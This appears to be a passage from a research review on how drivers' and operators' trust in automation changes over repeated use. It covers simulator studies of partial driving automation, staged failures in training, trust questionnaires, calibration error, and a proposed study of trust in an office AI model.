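*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test with two simulator studies of 22 and 23 people. Each person drove the same 25-minute city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The car's Level 2 automation handled traffic lights and pedestrians, but the driver had to watch the road. Cameras tracked drivers' eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any half-minute.

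In the first study, the car handled the whole route. In the second, it reached five system limits on every drive. Three were always at the same junctions, and the others depended on conditions such as heavy rain or a postal van in the lane. Each time, the car sounded a signal and displayed a takeover request four seconds before the automation switched off.

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, everyone experienced the same system failure. A construction barrier blocked the lane, and the car did not respond to it or to a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The display still showed that the automation was working. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had just under six seconds to act.

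| | No limits (22 drivers) | Five limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Drivers who had not stepped in by the sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Of those, drivers who came within 1.5 seconds of a collision or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Drivers who crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced limits reacted significantly faster (p = 0.039). If you picked one driver at random from each study, the one who had experienced limits would have reacted sooner about 67% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 84%. The counts in the table differ in the same direction but are too small to support a firm conclusion. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.19 for the difference between 8 of 22 drivers and 4 of 23, and a difference of one crash is too small to be informative.

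Nkusi and colleagues had considered that the opposite result was possible. Drivers of a car that announces its limits might learn to wait for an announcement, and so react slowly at the barrier, where none came.

It is less clear why they were faster. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the limits calibrated drivers' trust, but the two groups' trust already differed before the first drive (p = .017), when nobody had encountered a limit. The gap grew only slightly, from 0.74 standard deviations then to 0.86 before the fifth drive. Trust also changed in similar ways in both groups, tending to rise during the early drives, drop a little between them, and fall after the failure.

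The drivers may have differed in other ways too. The researchers ran the first study in spring 2024 and the second that autumn, so they did not assign people to the two conditions at random. In the group with limits, 35% drove every day, compared with 14% in the other group, and daily drivers may brake sooner whatever they think of the automation. The drivers with limits had also received at least 20 takeover requests before the failure, and that much practice could have made them faster without changing their trust.

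The eye-tracking data are inconclusive. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, probably because the car's warnings kept them from looking away more. Drivers with limits looked at the instrument display more often, which Nkusi and colleagues interpret as better monitoring. But takeover requests appeared on that display, so these drivers may have been reading messages or waiting for the next one. In the group without limits, glances away from the road seemed to grow longer over the first four drives. Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test the trend statistically.

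The studies also provide little evidence about rare events, because the car reached a limit every five minutes on average. At that rate, the commuter would have received 500 takeover requests in a hundred 25-minute trips. The studies do suggest that different kinds of experience can prepare drivers differently, even when each lasts two hours.

Some of the same researchers had argued for this in *Long-term is no term*, a 2025 review of research on long-term use. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), where they work, summarises the review as finding that the sequence and perceived quality of use, and not just its duration, shape trust and mental models. Nkusi and colleagues go further in their later paper, crediting the sequence and quality of key events "rather than" mere duration. The two simulator studies support only the milder claim. Everyone drove for the same length of time, so the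 researchers could not compare the effect of events with that of duration. Trust before each drive also rose over the five drives in both groups, so repetition evidently mattered too.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

A fairer comparison of the amount and kind of experience has to vary both. In their space capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to work with the aid for half an hour or two hours, with or without a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table lists how many students in each group of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

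| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

The amount of trouble-free use made no detectable difference. Of the 44 students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses, 6 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 of the 44 who had seen 20. But the difference between students with and without an earlier failure was significant. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, a shorter account of the same experiment, that all the students had been told beforehand that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Students therefore learned something from the failure that they had not learned from the warning.

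This is the best evidence that what happens during use can matter more than how long use lasts. It is still thin, because only 11 students made the mistake, and a sample that small could miss a moderate effect. Two hours is also short. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years, which laboratory studies have to compress into a few hours.

Among students who had seen no failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Manzey and colleagues had expected more good advice to lead to more mistakes. The result counts against the view that a clean record makes people careless, although the students may have become better at the task in the meantime.

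### Failures staged during training

If one early failure makes people more careful, trainers could stage one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 engineering students on a similar simulated life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault.

The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

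| Share of students who made the mistake | Warned only | Warned and shown missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The first row shows a large benefit from just two staged failures. Students who had seen the aid miss faults also monitored the system more closely while no alarm was on. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

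The benefit had disappeared by the second missed fault, because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. Training of this kind therefore helps most with the first real failure. It could save the life of a driver whose system first fails as the car approaches a barrier at motorway speed, though the gain may seem small in a laboratory, where people catch up after one mistake.

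The last row is less encouraging, because students who had seen missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the other group did. Both groups opened only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern from an earlier experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely when no alarm was on.

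A later experiment by other researchers tested whether such lessons last. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. The automation was fully reliable for some, misdiagnosed faults for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults relied far too much on the automation when it misdiagnosed a fault. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

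Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this narrowness, because operators can distrust one function of a system without distrusting the rest, which is the specificity that Lee and See recommend. The narrowness conflicts with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread from one function to another. It also makes training longer, because a few chosen experiences will not protect people against other kinds of failure, and the training has to include every important kind. The commuter who has practised with a car that drifts at roadworks may be no better prepared for one that brakes hard for no reason.

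A trainer can stage only the kinds of failure they know about, whereas ordinary use can also expose flaws that nobody thought to stage.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following bad advice. These conclusions conflict less with the training experiments than they appear to, because staged failures greatly reduced some mistakes but did not eliminate them, and because simple practice with a system that works differs from practice with one that fails.

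### Practising a takeover before the first real one

The same question arises for takeover requests at Level 3. Most experiments let participants practise a takeover beforehand. In one simulator study, researchers compared four groups. One had no preparation, one read a description of takeover requests, one experienced a request, and one did both. All four groups then dealt with two takeover situations.

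Preparation improved drivers' performance more in the first takeover than in the second. Bahner and colleagues found the same pattern with missed alarms. In both cases, the first event probably prepared everyone for the next one. The researchers also point out that experiments with practice sessions may hide how badly people handle a first takeover. Owners who never practise could do worse than the published results suggest.

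Drivers without preparation trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. Trust rose in all four groups during the experiment, so previewing the car's requests lowered trust but did not stop it from growing. A higher trust rating is not an advantage in itself, especially for the drivers who were least prepared for the first takeover.

Drivers whom Kraus and colleagues had prepared for a malfunction showed no significant drop in trust when it happened. Explaining a fault in advance may therefore lower a driver's trust at the start and steady it later.

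### A tutor in the car

Simulators are expensive, and few car buyers will spend an afternoon training in one. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) proposes teaching drivers on their ordinary trips instead. The tutor is a recorded voice with pictures on the windscreen. It introduces one function at a time, on an empty straight road, and gives the driver feedback when she tries it. It moves on to the next function only after she has driven safely with the first for some distance, such as 500 km.

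The tutor also reminds the driver what the car can and cannot do in rare situations when she is in a common situation that resembles one. In heavy rain, for example, it might remind her what the car can and cannot do in snow. This could counter the forgetting that Beggiato and colleagues observed in their road study. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe this feature as part of the design, but their experiment did not test it separately.

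They tested a prototype in a simulator with 38 people. Half used the tutor during ten short drives, while the other half spent ten minutes reading a brochure with the same information about the car. Everyone then took eight drives without the tutor, but only 11 people from each group returned two weeks later for eight more. The car could handle half of the situations and would crash in the rest unless the driver turned the automation off.

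| | Brochure | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Left the automation on when it was unsafe, first session | 27 | 13 |
| Same, second session | 16 | 12 |
| Same, two weeks later | 6 | 2 |
| Took over needlessly, two weeks later | 7 | 15 |

In the first session, people with the tutor left the automation on in unsafe situations about half as often as people who had read the brochure. They also tended to take over earlier. When fog hid slow cars ahead, they turned the automation off an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group. But the tutor was reminding them about fog as the weather changed, so these figures partly reflect that help rather than what they had learned.

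The later sessions are a better test of learning, and the advantage was smaller there. In a statistical model covering all three sessions, people with the brochure were more likely to rely on the car when it was unsafe, but the difference was not significant within either later session. Even without a tutor, the brochure group's share of unsafe decisions fell from 28% in the first session to 14% two weeks later, perhaps because people learned from their crashes, of which there were 24 in the first session alone. People may learn well from frequent failures with immediate consequences, whether or not a tutor explains them.

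### When staged failures cause needless distrust

A staged failure can show a driver accurately what may go wrong but give a very inaccurate idea of how often it does. In Bahner and colleagues' training, the aid failed on two of ten faults. If a trainee treats these as ordinary evidence, the simple count of successes and failures puts the aid's reliability at 75%. She would then need 288 uses without a failure before her estimate reached 99%. A trainee who had seen ten successes would start at 92% and need only 88.

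One remedy is to tell the trainee that the failures were staged and how often such failures really happen, so that she can ignore them when she estimates the system's reliability but still remember what they looked like. It is uncertain whether people can do this. On the Gothenburg test track, half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced drivers more than a briefing did, and two vivid failures might likewise influence a trainee more than being told that the failure rate is low.

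Some of the evidence is reassuring. *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulator study with 80 German and Chinese drivers. Takeover requests lowered trust only temporarily, and the drivers trusted the system more after using it than before. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the students who checked more after an early failure did not take significantly longer to reach a decision.

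The in-car tutor gives the clearest reason to doubt that a few chosen experiences can replace long exposure. In the second session, the two groups took over needlessly about equally often, with 16 cases in the brochure group and 14 in the tutor group. Two weeks later, the tutor group took over in 34% of the situations that the car could handle, compared with 16% for the brochure group, a difference that was just significant (p = .049). Much of the difference came from a drive in ordinary motorway traffic, where 5 of the 11 people in the tutor group took over, compared with 1 of the 11 in the brochure group. Perhaps the tutor group remembered that the car had many limits but forgot which ones.

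Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe situations are. Half the situations in the experiment were unsafe, and the tutor group's 8 additional needless takeovers were worthwhile because they came with 4 fewer unsafe decisions and 4 fewer crashes. If only one situation in 1,000 were more than the car could handle, and drivers behaved as they did two weeks after the training, the tutor would prevent one unsafe decision in about 11,000 situations and add about 2,000 needless takeovers.

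These numbers come from 22 people and could easily be far off. Even so, 2,000 small interruptions might be worth it to avoid one crash, if drivers were willing to accept them. But a driver who takes the wheel back in a third of ordinary situations may decide the assistant isn't worth switching on, and without using it she would have nothing to correct her impression.

Car makers face a similar choice when they decide how readily a car should ask for help. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that the car warn drivers too often rather than attempt situations it might not handle, and they report that drivers' acceptance of the system did not fall significantly when it announced its limits. But their drivers were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, while an owner who finds the requests tiresome can turn it off.

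## How to measure trust over repeated use

A researcher could measure how the failure at the roadworks affected the commuter's trust by giving her a questionnaire that evening, asking her for a rating every few minutes, or recording how soon she switches the assistant on again. These methods measure different things, and their results sometimes conflict. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Signals such as heart rate can track trust from moment to moment, but Okamura and Yamada point out that measuring them usually requires special hardware.

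### A questionnaire at the end

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Some researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve, while others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

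Because the scale has twelve items, one careless answer has little effect on the score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people, that tested the scale on descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car and a virtual assistant. Scores were higher when the description made the system sound competent or honest. Trust scores and a few other measures together explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to use the system. But these people had only read about the system and had just rated their trust in it, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real road.

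A twelve-statement scale is too long to answer every few minutes, so researchers usually give it once, at the end of a session. A single final score can't distinguish a driver whose trust collapsed and recovered from one whose trust never changed. It also relies on memory, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the weaknesses of questionnaires.

Researchers also disagree about what the scale measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car apparently did not slow for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said the sky was brown. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the answers better than a model with a single score. The two scores correlated at −0.70,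 which is strong but well short of the −1 expected if distrust were simply the absence of trust.

If trust and distrust are separate, a failure could make a driver suspicious of her car without greatly reducing her confidence in it, and a single score would not distinguish the two effects. But *Trust in automated vehicles* warns that a separate distrust score may be an artefact of how people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues can't easily rule this out, because all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. Reporting both scores is safer, since other researchers can still combine them.

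Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales also note that Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into the scale's statements without reporting how.

### One question, asked many times

To track how trust falls and recovers, researchers usually ask a single question repeatedly. Ebinger and colleagues asked theirs aloud eight times per drive. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) had drivers in a simulator rate their trust from 0 to 10 on a phone every 25 seconds.

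Critics object that a single question measures trust imprecisely and doesn't show why people gave the rating they did. *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends single questions only when there is no alternative, and then only with follow-up studies to support the findings. Ebinger and colleagues defend single questions for studies like theirs because one question can capture trust at a particular moment. Some earlier researchers had to pause the simulation to give a longer questionnaire.

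The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much precision is lost by using fewer statements. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, the seven trust statements had an internal consistency of 0.94, where 1 would mean no random error. If the statements are interchangeable, the formula gives about 0.87 for three statements and 0.69 for one, so roughly 30% of the variation in answers to a single statement would be noise. That noise matters little for the average of a large group, but a lot for a claim about how one person's trust changes.

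A three-statement version of Jian and colleagues' scale is a reasonable compromise. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found that the short version predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system in much the same way as the full scale. In the seconds after a swerve, even three statements may be too many, and a single question is better.

### A scale for one situation

The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving has six statements about the situation a driver has just been in. They cover whether she trusted the automation, whether she would have driven better herself, whether she could have done something else meanwhile, whether the situation was risky, whether the car made an unsafe judgement, and whether it reacted appropriately.

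An experiment with this scale shows how much the timing of a question matters. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) had 42 students watch short simulated clips of a Level 3 car approaching hazards. Each student did three sessions of 30 clips. In the first ten clips of every session, the car always succeeded for half the students and always failed for the other half. In the next 20, it succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session. Each clip paused before the car acted, and students said whether they would take over. They filled in the scale after each of the last 20 clips in each session.

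Scores on the scale followed the car's accuracy in those 20 clips, and the first ten made no significant difference. When choosing whether to take over, students who had begun with ten successes went along with the car more and changed their minds less. The car's later accuracy did not significantly affect these choices.

Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the two measures complement each other, and suggest that timing may explain why they differ. Students made their choices before seeing what the car did and gave their ratings afterwards. Most of the six statements concern what has just happened, so a student who has watched the car hit a truck will give it low marks whatever she expects next time. The statement directly about trust was one of only two that differed significantly between the groups, and averaging all six hid this difference. Researchers who want to know what drivers expect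 from their cars should therefore ask them before the next hazard as well as after the last one.

### What people do

Watching people's behaviour doesn't interrupt them, and they can't exaggerate it as easily as a rating. But every behavioural measure can change for reasons other than trust.

Eye-tracking measures how often a driver checks the road, but she may look up because she distrusts the car or because she is bored with her video. If the car warns inattentive drivers, as in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, all drivers may watch the road about equally often, however much they trust it. Ebinger and colleagues note that several driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others did not.

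Takeovers are easy to count but often too rare to be informative. In Payre and colleagues' experiment, nobody took over during the drive without a failure, so takeovers could not show whether some of those drivers trusted the system more than others. Payre and colleagues prefer to measure whether drivers go back to their word search, but they had no separate scores for each drive, so they couldn't check how closely this measure matched the ratings.

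Researchers can measure reliance on a decision aid by recording each person's own answer first, then counting how often people change their answers when the aid disagrees. Simply counting how often people accept the aid's advice overstates reliance, because it includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. The drawback of recording answers first is that people have to think the problem through before seeing the advice, which they might not do in ordinary use.

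Behavioural measures also fail when people stop using the system. Okamura and Yamada consider them practical for real-world settings but note that there may be nothing to observe without interaction. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system but hold different attitudes to it. One driver may leave a driving assistant on because she thinks it is dependable, and another because she is too tired to steer.

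### When ratings and behaviour disagree

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, some studies found a strong relationship between trust ratings and behaviour, while others found large differences between them.

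Trust can affect behaviour even when the correlation between them across people is low. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability, and a small rise in trust will change behaviour only for people who were already close to switching to the automated system. Both effects would weaken the correlation even if everyone acted on their trust.

Following the same people over time should help, because each person's trust can be compared with their own earlier trust. In John Lee's pasteurisation plant study, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained most of the variation in the use of automatic control. Trust ratings also partly matched behaviour in Payre and colleagues' experiment, where drivers who took over after either kind of failure gave lower ratings than those who didn't.

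Researchers who can record only behaviour should describe their results as reliance. Those who want to explain reliance should also ask people how well they think they would do without the system.

### Calibration error for one type of situation

Neither a rating nor a takeover shows whether a person's trust is right. For that, a researcher has to compare it with the system's reliability. For situation type k, the calibration error is

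E(k) = T(k) − R(k)

where R(k) is the system's reliability in that type of situation and T(k) is the user's estimate of it. Overtrust gives a positive error and undertrust a negative one.

Suppose the commuter's assistant has a reliability of 0.99 on motorways, which make up 95% of her use, and 0.80 in roadworks, which make up the other 5%. Her trust is 0.95 in both.

| | Share of use | Reliability | Trust | Calibration error |
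|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 95% | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| Roadworks | 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The overall error of −0.03 suggests that she is slightly too cautious, but she trusts the car too much at roadworks. In 1,000 uses she would expect 50 failures, and the car would have only about 20. In the 50 uses at roadworks she would expect two or three failures, and the car would have ten.

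The overall error can also grow when a dangerous error is corrected. If she has a fright at the roadworks and lowers her trust there to 0.80, her dangerous error disappears, but her overall error grows from −0.03 to −0.04. Averaging the errors without their signs would stop them cancelling out, but would still give roadworks only 5% of the weight. Researchers should report the error for each type of situation, along with how much harm a failure there could do.

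Trust and reliability are hard to compare because they are measured on different scales. Converting a trust rating of 6 out of 7 to 86% doesn't make it comparable to a reliability of 0.80, because one person's 6 may mean "it fails about once a year" and another's may mean "I feel comfortable". A better question is "In the next 100 roadworks, how many times would you have to step in?" The answer gives a probability but leaves out the emotional side of trust, so researchers still need a rating too. People also struggle with very small probabilities. Someone who answers "none" may be thinking of a failure rate of one in 200 or one in a million.

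Reliability is uncertain too. If the researchers saw the car handle 40 of 50 roadworks, their estimate of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.11, and the commuter's true error could be from about +0.04 to +0.26. Pooling records from many cars running the same software would make the estimate more precise. The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a takeover request counts as a failure.

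Walker and colleagues are less keen on objective measurement. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, they argue that assessing how trust relates to the system's capabilities gives more insight into how, why and when people use automation. For example, they consider a driver's trust well calibrated if she prepares to take control because she expects the car to ask her to, regardless of how the car performs. Such observations can help explain why a driver behaves as she does, but they can't show whether she expects two failures or ten, a difference that matters at roadworks.

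### Averages hide different kinds of people

Even in a single type of situation, an average over many people can describe hardly any of them. In Chung and Yang's drone task, participants moved a slider between no trust and absolute trust after each of 100 trials, and the researchers averaged the logarithms of the ratings. Converted back to a scale from 0 to 1, typical trust was 0.57 among the Bayesian decision makers, 0.38 among the oscillators and 0.12 among the disbelievers. The overall figure was 0.41, well below that of the Bayesian decision makers, who made up 70% of the participants, and far above that of the disbelievers.

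Some of these differences show up only in repeated ratings. The Bayesian decision makers scored 3.18 out of 5 on the questionnaire at the end and followed the detector without checking on 42% of trials. The oscillators scored 2.88 and did so on 40% of trials. A researcher with only these figures would probably have treated the two as one group, though the oscillators' trust had swung up and down throughout.

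Avetisyan and colleagues found similar groups among 70 students in a driving simulator. For some students, the car issued eight takeover requests. For others, half of the eight were false alarms, or the car missed half of the hazards. Trust rose during the drive among the 31 "believers", changed mostly in response to the latest event among the 23 "oscillators", and fell or stayed low among the 16 "disbelievers". Average trust was 0.69, 0.61 and 0.45 in the three groups, and 0.61 overall. The average curve for all students could look fairly flat even while the believers' trust was rising and some disbelievers' trust was falling.

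The groups are less firmly established than their names suggest. The statistical method, k-means clustering, divides people into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if those people differ only by degree. Chung and Yang chose three groups by a standard rule of thumb, but they cite two earlier studies that found only two groups. They sorted people using only trust ratings and how well their model fitted those ratings, while Avetisyan and colleagues used 48 measures, including personality, emotions and how the car had performed. In the study by Avetisyan and colleagues, a student could therefore end up among the disbelievers partly because of her personality or because her car had missed hazards.

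Noise in the answers to a single question can also make someone look like an oscillator. The swings in Chung and Yang's experiment were probably too large for noise alone to explain. The oscillators did as well at the task as the Bayesian decision makers, which counts against carelessness as an explanation.

Predicting a person's type in advance is harder still. Chung and Yang's model used seven personal characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, and was right 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were that type. Unlike that guess, the model did identify some disbelievers and oscillators. For now, researchers should plot each person's ratings before averaging them.

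### A plan for a long study

Walker and colleagues note that most studies of trust in automated vehicles use simulators and last about two hours per participant, while they expect calibration in real life to take days or weeks. They call for long studies on real roads, where people are physically at risk. Their advice on measurement is to:

- decide which kind of trust to measure, and in which system
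- use validated scales with their original wording
- measure trust before the first use and repeatedly afterwards
- work out in advance when trust is likely to change
- combine questionnaires with behaviour such as gaze.

They also want researchers to report how they compared trust with the system's performance, how they think trust leads to reliance, how they defined a situation, and what experience participants had.

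In a study of rare events, the car should log every trip, including uneventful ones. Each log entry should record the type of situation (from a list fixed in advance), any failure or takeover request, and what the driver did. The study also needs many drivers. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses and 300 owners each use the system 400 times, only about 100 of them would experience at least one failure.

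Drivers should rate their trust before and after each notable event. They should also rate it after ordinary trips, because if they are asked only after failures, they will soon learn that being asked means something went wrong. Answering questions may make people think harder about the system, so one group should answer them only at the start and end of the study.

After a failure, researchers should keep collecting trust ratings until trust has recovered or levelled off. They should follow drivers for equally long after early and late failures, because otherwise adding up the ratings makes early failures look worse. They should also define recovery beforehand and compare these drivers with similar drivers who had no failure. Leaving out drivers who haven't recovered when the study ends would make recovery look faster than it is, so the analysis should count them as "not recovered yet",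 as medical studies do with patients still ill at the last visit.

Rarity, surprise and harm tend to occur together on real roads, so observation alone can't separate their effects on trust. Researchers would need an experiment, which they could run more safely with an AI assistant than with a car.

### Applying the plan to an AI assistant used daily

Suppose office workers use an AI model every day to summarise tables, draft letters and answer factual questions. The software logs each request, the task type, the model version, and whether the worker accepted, edited or checked the answer. It also records how serious a mistake would be, since this affects how carefully people check.

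Users miss many errors, so their complaints are a poor measure of reliability. Reviewers should check a random sample of answers for each type of task. If they found 6 serious errors in 300 table summaries, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. To measure trust, users would estimate each month how many of the next 100 summaries will contain a serious error, and how many would if they wrote the summaries themselves. If the provider replaces the model, the reviewers have to start a new sample, because the old error rate may no longer apply.

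For the experiment, each worker also does ten prepared tasks a day for 20 working days, using an assistant whose answers the researchers control. Using prepared tasks keeps planted errors out of real work. The assistant gives everyone a wrong answer on the 200th task, and the groups differ in three ways.

| Property | One half of the workers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The 200th answer is the only error | Nine of the earlier answers were also wrong |
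| Surprise | No warning | A note just before says that the assistant often misreads this kind of table |
| Harm | The last error costs the worker $5 | The last error costs nothing |

Combining these gives eight groups. The warning is needed because rare errors are usually surprising too. If rarity still affected trust among workers who had seen the warning, surprise would be a less likely explanation. To check that the warning worked, the researchers should ask workers how likely the answer is to be wrong before they see it. Afterwards, they should ask whether the workers noticed the error.

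With 128 workers, each comparison in the table would be between two sets of 64, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Testing whether harm matters more when an error is also rare would take many more workers. Workers would have to consent to occasional planted errors, and knowing about them would make all the errors a little less surprising than in ordinary use.

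The prepared tasks would then continue without planted errors, and workers would rate their trust regularly until it settled. The researchers would also keep surveying workers who stopped using the assistant, asking why they stopped and whether they had moved to another one. Some workers won't reply, and the researchers should report how much the missing ratings could change the average. If 80 of 100 workers replied and their trust averaged 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 68 to 88.
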